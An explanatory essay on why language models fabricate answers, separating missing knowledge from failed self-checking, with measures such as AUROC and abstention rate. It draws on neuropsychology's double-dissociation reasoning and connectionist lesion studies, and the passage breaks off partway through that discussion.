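# Missing knowledge and failed checking in language model fabrication

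## What does it mean for a model to lack a fact, and what does it mean for it to fail to check?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of writing, and then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. In the process, the model stores a great deal of factual knowledge in its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. But models also produce false dates, nonexistent book titles and imaginary careers as fluently as they state facts. Researchers have attributed these errors to the model lacking knowledge, failing to use knowledge it has, and failing to notice that an answer is unreliable. They have not settled whether these are separate failures or one failure described in several ways.

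Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes asking Claude, the company's model, what sport Michael Batkin plays. Claude has no record of Batkin, and it correctly declined to answer. The researchers then artificially switched on the internal features that normally accompany a familiar name, and Claude replied, quite consistently, that Batkin plays chess. Maginative's *AI Hallucinations Are a Test-Taking Problem, Says OpenAI* reports that a chatbot asked for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a real but not widely known researcher at OpenAI, gave three different dates, all wrong.

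The answer "chess" for Batkin and a wrong birthday for Kalai look similar, but they may have different causes. Claude had nothing to recall about Batkin before or during the experiment, which changed only whether it refused to answer. Kalai does have a birthday, and a model that gets it wrong may never have seen the date in training, or may store it in a form that the question does not retrieve. Three different dates suggest that the model has not stored any particular one, but they do not prove it, since a differently worded question might have produced the right date. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) cautions more generally that similar outputs need not come from similar processes.

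### Fabrication, hallucination, confabulation

A fabrication here is a false, specific answer that the model presents as if it were known. Abstention is declining to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know". A wrong answer that the model labels as a guess is neither.

Most of the literature uses the word "hallucination", but papers define it differently. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, use it to mean a confident, plausible falsehood. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, count any answer that differs from the reference answer, regardless of the model's certainty. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also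 surveyed 24 of the first authors. Twenty-three thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. A hallucination rate from one paper may therefore include hedged guesses that another paper leaves out.

The meaning of "confabulation" also varies. Clinicians use it for the false accounts that some patients with brain damage give without intending to deceive. Anthropic uses it for any plausible but untrue response that a model generates once it has committed to answering, whereas Kim and colleagues reserve it for confident errors that persist however the question is reworded.

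### Four things that can go wrong

Behind a fabrication there may be any of the following, and usually more than one.

1. The model's parameters do not hold the fact. This is a knowledge gap.
2. The parameters hold the fact, but this question fails to bring it out. This is an access failure.
3. Nothing inside the model marks the wrong answer as doubtful. The monitoring signal, the internal quantity that should separate likely right answers from likely wrong ones, is weak.
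4. The signal marks the answer as doubtful and the model answers anyway. The answering threshold, the level of confidence above which it answers, is too low.

Nobody can read a list of facts off a model's parameters, so a knowledge gap has to be defined by testing. A model lacks a fact if none of the prompts researchers try produces the correct answer. Kalai and colleagues explain that gaps are unavoidable because arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer the ones missing from its training text. They adapt an old estimate by Alan Turing, in which the share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample approximates the share still unseen. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from pre-training should fabricate answers to at least a fifth of birthday questions. Models rarely err on national capitals, which appear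 in the text repeatedly. The result applies to a stylised setting and to a model before any later training, which can still teach it to abstain.

Access failures are easier to overlook. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that can state where the band Oasis played its first gig (the Boardwalk club) but cannot name the famous band that first played at the Boardwalk. On 2,150 facts drawn from Wikipedia, they found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 held 95–98% of them, yet failed to recall 25–33% when they had to answer without reasoning first. The recall figure depends on a strict test, in which a model had to answer four versions of the question, two of them in reverse. The 95–98% figure comes from Wikipedia, which is among the texts developers are most likely to train on, so we should not expect the same result for the birthdays of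 private people.

A weak signal may be real but track the wrong thing. In Anthropic's account, Claude refuses by default, through a circuit that stays on unless a "known entity" feature suppresses it. That feature can activate when Claude recognises a name but has no other information about the person, and so suppress the refusal. It tracks whether the name is familiar, which is only a rough guide to whether the model can supply the person's birthday.

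*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) best illustrates the low threshold. The researchers compared two scores in ten models just before each began its reply. They took the score of the strongest word that would start an answer and subtracted the score of the strongest word that would start an abstention. This margin was higher for an answerable question than for an unanswerable one 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance, so the scores carried information about answerability. Yet the margin still favored answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

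Nguyen and colleagues call this a failure of control and not of knowledge, which seems only partly right. The signal ranks correctly 81% of the time and wrongly 19% of the time, so it was misleading on some of those 27% of questions. The models also leaned towards abstaining on about 32% of the questions they could have answered, and raising the threshold would have reduced one error while increasing the other. The study also covered answers to questions that had no good answer (for example, because a passage was missing or the matter had no definite answer), but not wrong answers to answerable questions.

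### Knowing but erring is not the same as failing to check

It is tempting to sort fabrications into two piles: the model did not know, or it knew and failed to check. The piles are badly drawn. To say that a model knew but erred is to say something about where the right answer was. To say that it failed to check is to say something about what became of the wrong one. A model can suffer an access failure, register that its answer is doubtful, and abstain; it knew, it would have erred, and it fabricated nothing. A model that never held the fact can do the same. (The *HACK* categories keep the two matters apart, as separate axes of knowledge and certainty.)

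So a fabrication about an unknown fact needs two conditions at once, ignorance and a failure to withhold. In symbols:

P(fabrication) = P(best available answer is wrong) × P(model answers, given that its best answer is wrong)

The first factor covers knowledge gaps and access failures, and the second covers weak signals and low thresholds. This split is true by the definition of conditional probability, so it leaves open whether a model has separate machinery for each factor. The same internal process could well drive both.

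### Confidence and a threshold

Most of this work is based on a model of how people answer questions from memory, proposed by Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*. In this model, a person retrieves a best candidate answer, estimates the probability that it is correct (monitoring), and compares that probability with a criterion (control). The person gives the answer if the probability exceeds the criterion and withholds it otherwise.

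Their eyewitness example shows why it helps to keep the parts distinct. Suppose she remembers very little of the event. If a lawyer makes her answer every question, she will do badly. But if her monitoring is perfect and she is allowed to decline, she will give only the few details she has right, so her testimony will contain no errors. If her monitoring is poor, being allowed to decline will hardly help her.

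The confidence threshold above which a model should answer depends on the stakes. Kalai and colleagues calculate it for a scoring rule that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention, and −L for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L, which is positive when p > L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 0.75. Most benchmarks don't penalize wrong answers, so the threshold is zero and the best policy is to guess every time. When the researchers stated the penalty in the prompt, four leading models of late 2025 abstained more as it rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four still scored below zero, worse than if they had never answered. Either inflated confidence or a threshold that moved too little would produce that result.

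The scheme is an idealisation, and Koriat and Goldsmith called theirs deliberately schematic. No one has shown that a language model contains a stage where it compares one number with another. Nguyen's margin comes close to showing this, since its sign matched what the models went on to do in 97.6% of cases. Koriat and Goldsmith also distinguished two ways of disregarding doubt. The threshold may be set too low, or the decision may hardly depend on the signal. Changing the threshold can correct only the first.

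### Three measures

Forced-choice accuracy measures knowledge as the share of questions a model answers correctly when it isn't allowed to abstain. The questions need not be multiple choice. This share is a lower bound on what the model knows, because failing to retrieve a known fact scores the same as lacking it. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a correct answer can also be marked wrong if it takes a form that the answer key omits.

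AUROC measures the signal as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Nguyen's 81% is also an AUROC, but for answerable against unanswerable questions. Psychologists call answering a type 1 task and judging one's own answer a type 2 task, terms that *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) applies to language models. AUROC depends only on how the answers are ranked, so a model that gave every right answer a confidence of 0.41 and every wrong one 0.40 would score a perfect 1, although the numbers would be useless as probabilities. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and the actual share correct, is a different property.

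The abstention rate indicates a model's threshold only when read alongside the other two measures, because a model that knows more will abstain less at the same threshold. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) asked 14 models 3,000 questions, some about fabricated people and some about obscure but true facts. Questions about fabricated people have no correct answer, so they test almost nothing but whether a model withholds one, and the models differed most on these questions. Across the whole set, Claude 4.5 Haiku abstained or hedged on 86% of questions and GPT-5.4-mini on 28%, yet GPT-5.4-mini's confidence was better calibrated when it answered. There was no clear correlation between how often models abstained or hedged and how well calibrated they were, but with only 14 models, this is weak evidence that the two are independent.

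An invented example shows how the measures work together. Two models face the same 100 questions, and each fabricates 20 times.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Forced-choice accuracy | 40% | 80% |
| AUROC | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Abstention rate | 44% | 0% |
| Wrong answers when forced | 60 | 20 |
| Wrong answers given when free to abstain | 20 | 20 |

Only 40 of Model A's 100 answers are right, but it screens its answers tolerably well. Its confidence is either high or low, and it answers only when confidence is high, so it gives 36 of the 40 right answers and 20 of the 60 wrong ones. Model B has twice as many right answers but does no screening, because its confidence is the same for every answer.

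If Model A learned 30 of the facts it lacks and its screening stayed the same, its fabrications would fall from 20 to 10. No threshold helps Model B, because any threshold makes it answer either every question or none. Suppose instead that Model B's confidence were high for 76 of its 80 right answers and 2 of its 20 wrong ones, and low for the rest. With the threshold still below both levels, it would fabricate 20 times as before, but its AUROC would be 0.925. Raising the threshold to between the two levels would cut the fabrications to 2 but also withhold four right answers.

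Real models partly show this pattern. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) compared each model's accuracy on all its answers with its accuracy on the half it was most confident in. Models with better monitoring gained more accuracy from keeping only that half (a rank correlation of 0.80), but their accuracy on that half depended mainly on how much they got right to begin with.

### Why the difference matters in practice

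A model that lacks a fact needs new information, through more training data or a search tool. A model that holds a fact but fails to recall it may not need new information. Calderon and colleagues found that letting a model reason before it answers recovered 40–65% of the facts that it held but could not directly recall. A model that fails to check whether it knows a fact needs to get better at declining to answer, through a better signal of what it knows, a higher threshold for answering, or both.

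Developers who misidentify why a model fabricates may choose the wrong fix. Of the 91 papers in the audit by Kim and colleagues, 15% concluded that models needed external knowledge, and most of those had not tried rephrasing the question. Accuracy scores also don't show how often a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining. Kalai and colleagues report that OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, but o4-mini answered nearly everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it abstained more often. More knowledge will never remove the need to abstain, since some facts, such as certain people's birthdays, appear in no public source.

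### Looking inside the model

Accuracy, AUROC and abstention rate describe behaviour, which alone cannot settle whether recall and checking rely on different mechanisms. To investigate that, researchers interfere with the model, much as neuropsychologists compare patients with different brain injuries. They most hope to find a double dissociation, in which one kind of damage impairs recall and spares checking while another kind does the reverse. Understanding these experiments requires some knowledge of the parts of a transformer, the design that nearly all current language models share.

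A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. Each layer in turn adds its output to this list, and the final list determines the scores for the next token. Because the stream is a running sum, researchers can estimate how far each component pushed the model towards answering or abstaining. Nguyen and colleagues used this method to split their margin into contributions from each component.

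Attention layers move information between tokens. In a question about Michael Jordan's sport, they let the last position, where the answer will begin, use the earlier name. Each layer contains several attention heads, which run in parallel and can specialise.

Feedforward layers, also called MLP layers, process each position separately. Studies have traced much of factual recall through these layers, so they are an obvious place to look for stored facts.

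Probing means training a small classifier, called a probe, to read some property from the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while it runs. The property might be whether the answer the model is about to give will be right. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it.

Ablation means switching off part of a model, such as a layer, a head or a single neuron, to see what changes. Almost any damage makes the model somewhat worse, so a careful study also removes randomly chosen parts of the same size for comparison.

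Steering means adding a chosen vector to a model's activations while it runs, without changing its parameters. Anthropic used this general kind of intervention on the Batkin question, and it changed whether Claude answered without giving Claude any information about Batkin.

Fine-tuning trains the model further on selected examples, which changes its parameters. It can add facts, sharpen the signal and move the threshold together, so its effects are the hardest of the four to attribute to a single cause.

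## How do neuropsychologists infer separate processes from selective damage?

Neuropsychologists study how the mind is organised by looking at which abilities people lose after brain damage and which they keep. In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber explained why an injury that destroys one ability and leaves another intact is not enough to show that the two depend on separate parts of the brain, and what further evidence would support that conclusion. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) reconstructs his argument and follows its later use in cognitive neuropsychology, the field that tests theories of normal thinking against patterns of impairment.

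### Teuber's argument

Damage to the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, impairs visual discrimination, the ability to tell things apart by sight. Suppose a patient with this damage can still tell things apart by touch. This is a single dissociation, in which one kind of damage impairs one task and spares another. The temporal lobes might serve sight and not touch, but Teuber pointed out that they might serve both, with sight more vulnerable to damage there.

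He took this worry from Karl Lashley's work on rats. Lashley reported that rats could no longer run a complex maze after losing more than 15% of the cortex, whichever part it was, but could still run a simpler maze after losing as much as 50%. A rat missing 30% of its cortex would therefore fail the complex maze but run the simpler one. That result wouldn't show that rats have separate brain systems for hard and easy mazes.

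Teuber argued that the case for separate systems would be much better if damage somewhere else had the reverse effect, impairing touch and sparing sight. He named the combined pattern a double dissociation. If patient A has the temporal damage and patient B has the other injury, the inference runs like this:

1. Patient A has trouble with sight, so visual discrimination depends on an area that includes A's injury.
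2. Patient B has no trouble with sight, so that area does not extend as far as B's injury.
3. Patient B has trouble with touch, so touch is not simply the hardier of the two abilities. The likeliest reason that A kept it is that it does not depend on the area that A lost.

The same reasoning with the patients swapped suggests that touch depends on an area that sight does not need.

Teuber overstated the case when he thought that a double dissociation would give "conclusive proof" of separate processes. Lawrence Weiskrantz, an early commentator, objected that the conclusion does not follow logically, and later described the reasoning as a pragmatic argument that was no less valuable for being one. Davies likewise treats it as an inference to the best explanation, which a better explanation can overturn. Simulations of small neural networks have since provided several competing explanations.

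### HM and KF

The best-known patient in the study of memory is HM, a young man with severe epilepsy. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed tissue from the inner side of both his temporal lobes, probably including the front two-thirds of the hippocampus. *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) describes the result. HM's IQ was 112, up from 104 before the operation, but his memory quotient was 67, where 100 is average. Half an hour after lunch he could not name anything he had eaten, or remember having eaten. Yet he could still repeat back six digits in order, a normal score for short-term memory.

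On its own, HM's case is a single dissociation, and it fit the leading theory of the 1960s, which held that new information reached long-term memory through short-term memory. If so, long-term memory needed everything that short-term memory needed and something more, and the surgery could have destroyed only the extra part.

But the theory also implied that anyone who lost short-term memory would lose the ability to form long-term memories. KF, a patient whose left parietal lobe had been damaged by a head injury, was a counterexample. When he heard two digits, he could recall only the first, but he learned pairs of words at a normal level. Tim Shallice, who later studied him with Elizabeth Warrington, had at first told her that such a case was "theoretically impossible". Together, the cases of HM and KF shifted support towards theories in which information can reach long-term memory without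 passing through the store that holds spoken digits.

Whether an ability counts as spared depends on the test, though. Scoville and Milner found that HM's immediate recall of stories and drawings was far below average. The claim that his short-term memory survived relies on tests such as repeating digits, and a researcher who had used only stories might have missed the dissociation. The choice of tests also limits how many abilities a study can separate. Brenda Milner told the AAAS (2013), the American science association, that HM learned at a normal rate to trace a drawing seen in a mirror, although at the end he did not know that he had ever tried it before. Tests using digits or word pairs would not have revealed this learning.

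### Three assumptions

The step from two damaged people to a theory of the undamaged mind rests on three assumptions, which Davies sets out.

Modularity is the assumption that the mind consists of somewhat independent components, as a stereo system does. The components need not be wholly separate or each occupy a single place in the brain. Cognitive neuropsychologists therefore dropped Teuber's requirement that the two patients have injuries in different locations, since they want to know which components the mind has, regardless of where they are in the brain.

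Subtractivity is the assumption that damage can remove or weaken components but cannot add new ones, and that the surviving components function as before. A patient who learns to compensate for a difficulty may still fit this assumption, because they may be using components that already existed. If the brain built new machinery after an injury, the patient's performance would reflect that machinery rather than the normal mind.

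Universality is the assumption that all healthy people have the same basic arrangement of mental components, even if those components work better in some people than in others. If this assumption were false, HM's and KF's memories might have been organised differently before their injuries, and combining their results would prove little. Universality does not justify averaging patients' results, because two people with the same diagnosis may have lost different components. Averaging HM's and KF's results would suggest a moderate impairment in both kinds of memory and hide the double dissociation.

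### When one resource is enough

Neuropsychologists divide dissociations into two kinds. In a classical dissociation, a patient performs normally on one task and below the normal range on another. In a strong dissociation, the patient performs below the normal range on both tasks but much worse on one. Either kind may be a resource artefact, meaning that it arises because one task needs more of a shared resource than the other. This applies even to a classical dissociation, which looks like better evidence of separate processes because one ability seems intact.

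A performance-resource curve plots how well someone does a task against how much of a resource remains. The resource might be attention, working memory or the amount of working tissue in one component. Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003), in *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*, imagine two patients who differ only in how much of the resource they have left, 75% for one and 30% for the other. Performance on one task falls in proportion to the loss. Performance on the other follows an S-shaped curve, hardly changing until about 30% of the resource has gone and then dropping steeply. The scores below are invented to fit curves of those shapes.

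| Resource left | Score on the proportional task | Score on the S-shaped task |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (healthy) | 100 | 100 |
| 75% (Patient 1) | 75 | 98 |
| 30% (Patient 2) | 30 | 10 |

Patient 1 does better on the S-shaped task than on the proportional one, and Patient 2 shows the opposite pattern. Someone comparing these scores might infer a double dissociation, even though both tasks depend on a single resource that both patients have partly lost.

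The sign that something is wrong is that Patient 2 does worse than Patient 1 on both tasks. Shallice therefore recommended comparing the patients with each other on each task. Patient 1 must beat Patient 2 on one task and lose to Patient 2 on the other, a pattern known as a cross-over. A single resource cannot produce it, provided that having more of the resource never makes performance worse. If Patient 1 wins on the first task, Patient 1 must have more of the resource. But then Patient 1 must do at least as well on the second task too. In symbols, where r₁ and r₂ are the amounts the patients have left and f and g are the curves for the two tasks:

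f(r₁) > f(r₂) implies r₁ > r₂, which implies g(r₁) ≥ g(r₂)

A double dissociation can support this inference even when the measures are imperfect. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* (Schmidt, Wolkersdorfer and colleagues, 2026), which applies similar reasoning to perception, compares a measure to a mechanical barometer. The needle may sometimes stick, as long as it does not systematically move the wrong way. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* formally proves that when both measures meet a condition of this sort, a double dissociation between them cannot come from a single source. A single dissociation needs a much better measure because it relies on one measure staying unchanged, and a measure that responds poorly to small changes may do so even when the underlying ability was affected.

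Two classical dissociations can occur without a convincing cross-over. Suppose 80 is the lowest normal score on both tasks. Patient A scores 95 on the first task and 79 on the second, while Patient B scores 50 and 81. Both dissociations are classical because each patient is normal on one task and impaired on the other. But B outscores A by only two points on the second task, which could easily be chance. A single resource would explain the scores if performance on the second task fell to about 80 after mild damage and then levelled off. A clear cross-over is therefore stronger evidence for separate processes than one score in the normal range.

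A cross-over rules out the possibility that both tasks depend on a single shared resource, but the tasks could still share components. For instance, both tasks might use the same two components, with each task relying more on a different one.

### Deciding that a dissociation exists

The example of 79 and 81 also shows why researchers have to decide statistically whether there is a dissociation to explain. They often set the lower limit of normal performance at two standard deviations below the average for healthy people. A patient who scores 1.9 standard deviations below average on one task and 2.1 below on another then counts as normal on the first and impaired on the second, although the two scores barely differ.

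John Crawford, Paul Garthwaite and Colin Gray addressed this in 2003 by adding a test of the difference between the two scores. By their definition, a patient shows a classical dissociation only if one score is significantly below that of healthy controls, the other is not, and the gap between them is significantly unusual compared with the gaps among controls. For a strong dissociation, both scores must be significantly low and the gap must again be unusual. The gap has to be compared with those of controls because healthy people are also better at some things than at others. *On the Relation between Face and Object Recognition in Developmental Prosopagnosia* (2016), a study of lifelong face blindness, included two people who scored normally in tests with houses, cars and other objects. Their normal scores met only part of the definition, so the researchers also had to test whether the gap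 between faces and objects was larger than expected in the normal population.

Without such safeguards, researchers can find dissociations that don't exist. In *Detecting dissociations in single-case studies*, Crawford and Garthwaite (2006) simulated patients with exactly equal deficits on two tasks, so any dissociation was a false alarm. In the worst case, 55.1% of these patients met conventional criteria for a classical or strong dissociation. *Evaluation of criteria for classical dissociations in single case* (2005) also reported very high error rates for the conventional criteria, and acceptable ones for Crawford and Garthwaite's criteria.

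Stricter tests can still miss a real dissociation. In the 2006 simulations, the chance of correctly identifying either kind, strong or classical, was generally low to moderate, and the tests more often than not labelled patients with strong dissociations as classical. Crawford and Garthwaite doubted that the distinction was very useful in practice. *Simple dissociations for a higher-powered neuropsychology* proposes that an unusually large gap between scores on the two tasks should be enough to show a dissociation, whether or not either score is abnormal, which makes real dissociations easier to detect. But according to the *singcar vignette*, a guide to software for these tests, studies of single patients inherently cannot control how often they miss an effect. Failing to find a dissociation in one patient is therefore weak evidence that two abilities go together.

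How surprising a gap is also depends on how closely the two abilities normally go together. Bates and colleagues examined 157 patients with suspected language problems, mostly after strokes on the left side of the brain. Scores for naming objects and naming actions had a correlation of 0.84. If the scores had been unrelated, about 79 patients should have been above average on one and below average on the other, but only 20 were. With a stricter definition, which required a score one standard deviation above average on one task and one below on the other, chance alone would have produced nine or ten cases. There were none. (Bates and colleagues call this a "strong" dissociation, but it is not the strong dissociation described above.)

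The strict definition missed patients whose gaps were modest but still unusual for two abilities so closely linked. When the researchers accounted for the correlation and looked for patients outside the range expected to contain 90% of cases, they found ten. A lenient definition can instead count too many dissociations. Under one, 17 of 146 patients dissociated on two tests of hemispatial neglect, a condition in which patients fail to attend to one side of space, compared with 5 of 157 for objects and actions. But the two neglect tests had a correlation of 0.60 and were designed to detect the same deficit, while researchers had expected nouns and verbs to dissociate. A raw count of dissociations would therefore have given stronger evidence of separate processes for the wrong pair.

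### From patients to models

To apply this scheme to a language model, we replace the brain injury with an intervention, such as an ablation, and the two tasks with tests of knowledge and monitoring. We can measure knowledge by forced-choice accuracy and monitoring by AUROC. A double dissociation needs one intervention that impairs knowledge but spares monitoring and another that does the reverse, and would fill the table as follows.

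| | Knowledge | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| **Intervention 1** | Impaired: when it has to answer, the model gets fewer questions right, however researchers word them. | Spared: its confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones, so it declines many of the questions it can no longer answer. |
| **Intervention 2** | Spared: when it has to answer, the model gets as many questions right as before. | Impaired: its confidence no longer separates right from wrong, so it fabricates where it used to abstain and withholds some answers it has. |

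In a hypothetical example of this difference, an intact model is given 100 questions. Its confidence is high for 90% of its right candidate answers and 20% of its wrong ones, and it gives an answer only when confidence is high. Intervention 1 halves the number of right candidate answers but doesn't change those percentages. Intervention 2 keeps the same candidate answers, but makes confidence high for 60% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones.

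| | Intact | Intervention 1 | Intervention 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers when forced | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Abstentions | 38 | 59 | 40 |
| Right answers given when free to abstain | 54 | 27 | 36 |
| Fabrications | 8 | 14 | 24 |

Both interventions increase fabrication, so counting only false answers would not distinguish them. Measuring the abstention rate would not reveal the damage done by Intervention 2 either, because the model still abstains about as often as before, but on the wrong questions.

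Each row alone is only a single dissociation. If telling right answers from wrong ones takes finer information than producing right answers, mild damage almost anywhere might reduce AUROC without changing accuracy, much as brain damage impaired Lashley's rats on the complex maze first. The cross-over answers this objection. It requires accuracy to be lower after Intervention 1 than after Intervention 2, AUROC to be lower after Intervention 2 than after Intervention 1, and both differences to be larger than chance would produce.

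AUROC is an imperfect measure of monitoring. It ignores the answering threshold, so an intervention that made the intact model answer every question would raise its fabrications from 8 to 40 without changing either measure in the table. AUROC also depends on which answers are wrong. Intervention 1 turns right answers into wrong ones, and if the new errors are easier to recognise than the old ones, AUROC could rise without monitoring improving.

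Some assumptions of cognitive neuropsychology hold better for language models than others. Researchers can apply both interventions to identical copies of one model, whereas with HM and KF they must assume that the two patients started out alike. Universality matters only when they extend the result to other models. Modularity is still an assumption, and a doubtful one for a system in which every layer adds to the same residual stream. Subtractivity suits ablation best, although the remaining layers may partly compensate for the loss. Steering and fine-tuning can both add something to the model, so a change after either may reflect the addition rather than how the original model worked.

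## Why can a double dissociation appear without two separate processes?

A clear cross-over makes it hard to maintain that two tasks depend on one shared resource. Researchers usually go further and conclude that each task has its own process. Critics have mostly attacked that further step, often by damaging small neural networks. In these networks, numbers pass from input units through one or more hidden layers to output units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units. A network's builders know whether it has a separate part for each task. If they damage a network without separate parts and still find a double dissociation, the usual conclusion is wrong about that network and may be wrong about people.

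### Two places to damage one network

CAV and PW were patients with severe reading problems. CAV read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while PW read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones. Each patient did better on the kind of word that the other found harder, which seems to require separate processes for abstract and concrete words.

In 1995 David Plaut showed that a single network could produce a double dissociation. As Bullinaria describes it in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, the network had 32 units for the letters of a word, 98 for features of its meaning and 61 for its sounds. Activity passed from letters to meaning through ten hidden units, and from meaning to sounds through ten more. The meaning units also exchanged activity with ten "clean-up" units. The direct path from the letters roughly approximated the meaning, and the clean-up loop then pulled it towards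 the exact meaning of one of the 40 words the network had learned. The sound units had a similar loop.

Every connection took part in reading both concrete and abstract words. Plaut gave concrete words more features of meaning, so the clean-up loop became better at repairing concrete words than abstract ones.

Plaut then damaged the network in two places. When he removed 20% of the connections between the letters and the first hidden layer, the network read abstract words much worse and concrete words only somewhat worse. The rough approximations were now rougher, but the loop could still repair many of the concrete ones. When he removed 70% of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units, the network's reading of concrete words declined more, because it had depended more on repair.

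He also compared lesions of equal size at a single site that differed only in the connections he happened to remove. Some left the network worse at abstract words, others at concrete words. The place and extent of the damage therefore did not determine which deficit followed.

The result from two sites undermines the method less than it first appears to, because the direct path and the clean-up loop do different jobs, and the double dissociation correctly indicated that the network had more than one part. It would be a mistake, though, to call one part the process for concrete words and the other the process for abstract words. This argument does not apply to the lesions at a single site.

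McClelland and Lupyan, in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, produced an even sharper crossover in a network that formed the past tenses of English verbs. Undamaged, the network got every verb right. A copy trained after 80% of its connections were removed got 75% of regular verbs right but only 22% of exceptions. They left another copy intact but hid the regular ending from it 60% of the time during training, to imitate a child who has trouble hearing the final sound of "liked". It got 38% of regular verbs and 97% of exceptions right. They concede that a real hearing problem would also affect some exceptions, so the contrast is probably exaggerated. Still, one system handled both kinds of verb, and although the two impairments were different, one was in the training material rather than in any part of the network.

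### Why size matters

In *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, Bullinaria and Chater (1993) trained a network with 8 inputs, 16 hidden units and 8 outputs to copy strings of eight binary digits. If the first four digits were all the same, the network had to flip the last three instead of copying them. This gave 224 strings that followed the copying rule and 32 exceptions. Some of the strongest dissociations they found are listed below.

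| Damage | Errors on the rule | Errors on exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden unit removed | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| A different hidden unit removed | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| One connection removed | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| A different connection removed | 41.5% | 0.0% |
| All connections rescaled together | 0.0% | 96.9% |

Damage to a single connection could produce either deficit. Tim Shallice had already objected to earlier demonstrations like this because individual units matter so much in a very small network that each one is in effect a module. The network in the table had twice as many hidden units as it needed, but that was evidently still too few to avoid this problem.

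When Bullinaria and Chater used larger networks in 1995, they found single dissociations instead of double ones. Random damage destroyed the exceptions first and the regular items later. Bullinaria attributes this to how networks learn. Training a reading network on "dint" also improves its performance on "tint", because the same adjustments suit both words, while training it on "pint" makes its performance on "tint" worse. Regular items therefore reinforce one another, and by the end of training it takes more damage to cause errors on them.

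He found that a network may need tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units to avoid the artefact. As a check, he suggests confirming that no single contribution to an output unit is large compared with the total of all its contributions. In a network with 30 hidden units, many individual contributions were larger than the total because others partly cancelled them out, so removing one could change the answer completely. With 100 hidden units, very few contributions were larger than the total.

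Bullinaria argues that Plaut's double dissociation is compatible with Bullinaria and Chater's results, although many readers took it as proof that they were wrong. Damage to each of Plaut's two sites tended to harm one kind of word more, as expected from the larger networks. The double dissociation came from comparing two sites with different functions. The remaining disagreement is over whether to call those sites modules, a word Bullinaria would rather drop.

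That explanation seems right for the comparison between sites, but it accounts less well for how equal lesions at one site could produce opposite deficits. However, Plaut's hidden and clean-up layers had only ten units each, so the opposite deficits may themselves be an artefact of the layers' small size.

Bullinaria also found an exception to his conclusion. Frequent practice protects an item from damage, as regularity does. He trained networks on 200 regular and 20 irregular items, and varied how often the irregular ones appeared. When they appeared about 30 times as often, the two kinds of protection roughly balanced. Light damage then destroyed mostly regular items, and heavy damage destroyed mostly irregular ones. Removing hidden units and removing connections upset the balance at different rates, so he could choose amounts of each that produced a full cross-over double dissociation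 in a network with no separate parts.

This took careful tuning, and Bullinaria asks whether it is unnatural. But natural language has a similar balance. Rare irregular words tend to disappear or become regular, so the irregular words that survive are mostly common. An experiment that compares regular with irregular words may therefore also compare rare words with common ones.

### The tails of a bell curve

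In the examples so far, either the damage differed in place or kind, or the network was very small. Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, argue that chance can produce a double dissociation without either condition. Their network had 200 hidden units and learned to form the plurals of 2,280 nouns and the past tenses of 946 verbs. They made 1,065 damaged copies, removing a random 3% of the connections from each.

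The damage was equally severe every time, but its effects varied widely. Scores on regular verbs formed a skewed bell curve, with most copies moderately impaired and a few hardly or severely impaired. Scores on different kinds of word were only loosely correlated, so some copies did well on regular verbs and badly on irregular nouns, and others did the reverse. Juola and Plunkett compare this to what a neurologist sees in an emergency ward, where most patients with head injuries have no very interesting pattern of symptoms and the few who do get written up in journals. Searching through enough patients would turn up opposite extremes even if everyone had the same single system.

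Part of this spread comes from which words were tested. The intact network got only 20 of the 26 irregular nouns right, so each of those nouns that a damaged copy lost lowered its score by 5% of that baseline. A few words could move a copy from one end of the curve to the other. There were more than 800 regular verbs, so the choice of words can't explain the spread in their scores.

Plunkett and Bandelow, in *Stochastic approaches to understanding dissociations in inflectional morphology*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale, and Davies reports the counts. They made 13,720 random lesions, each removing 1% of the connections. They called a lesioned copy intact on a kind of word if it kept at least 95% of its original performance, and impaired if it kept half or less. 126 copies were intact on regular verbs and impaired on irregular ones, and one copy showed the reverse.

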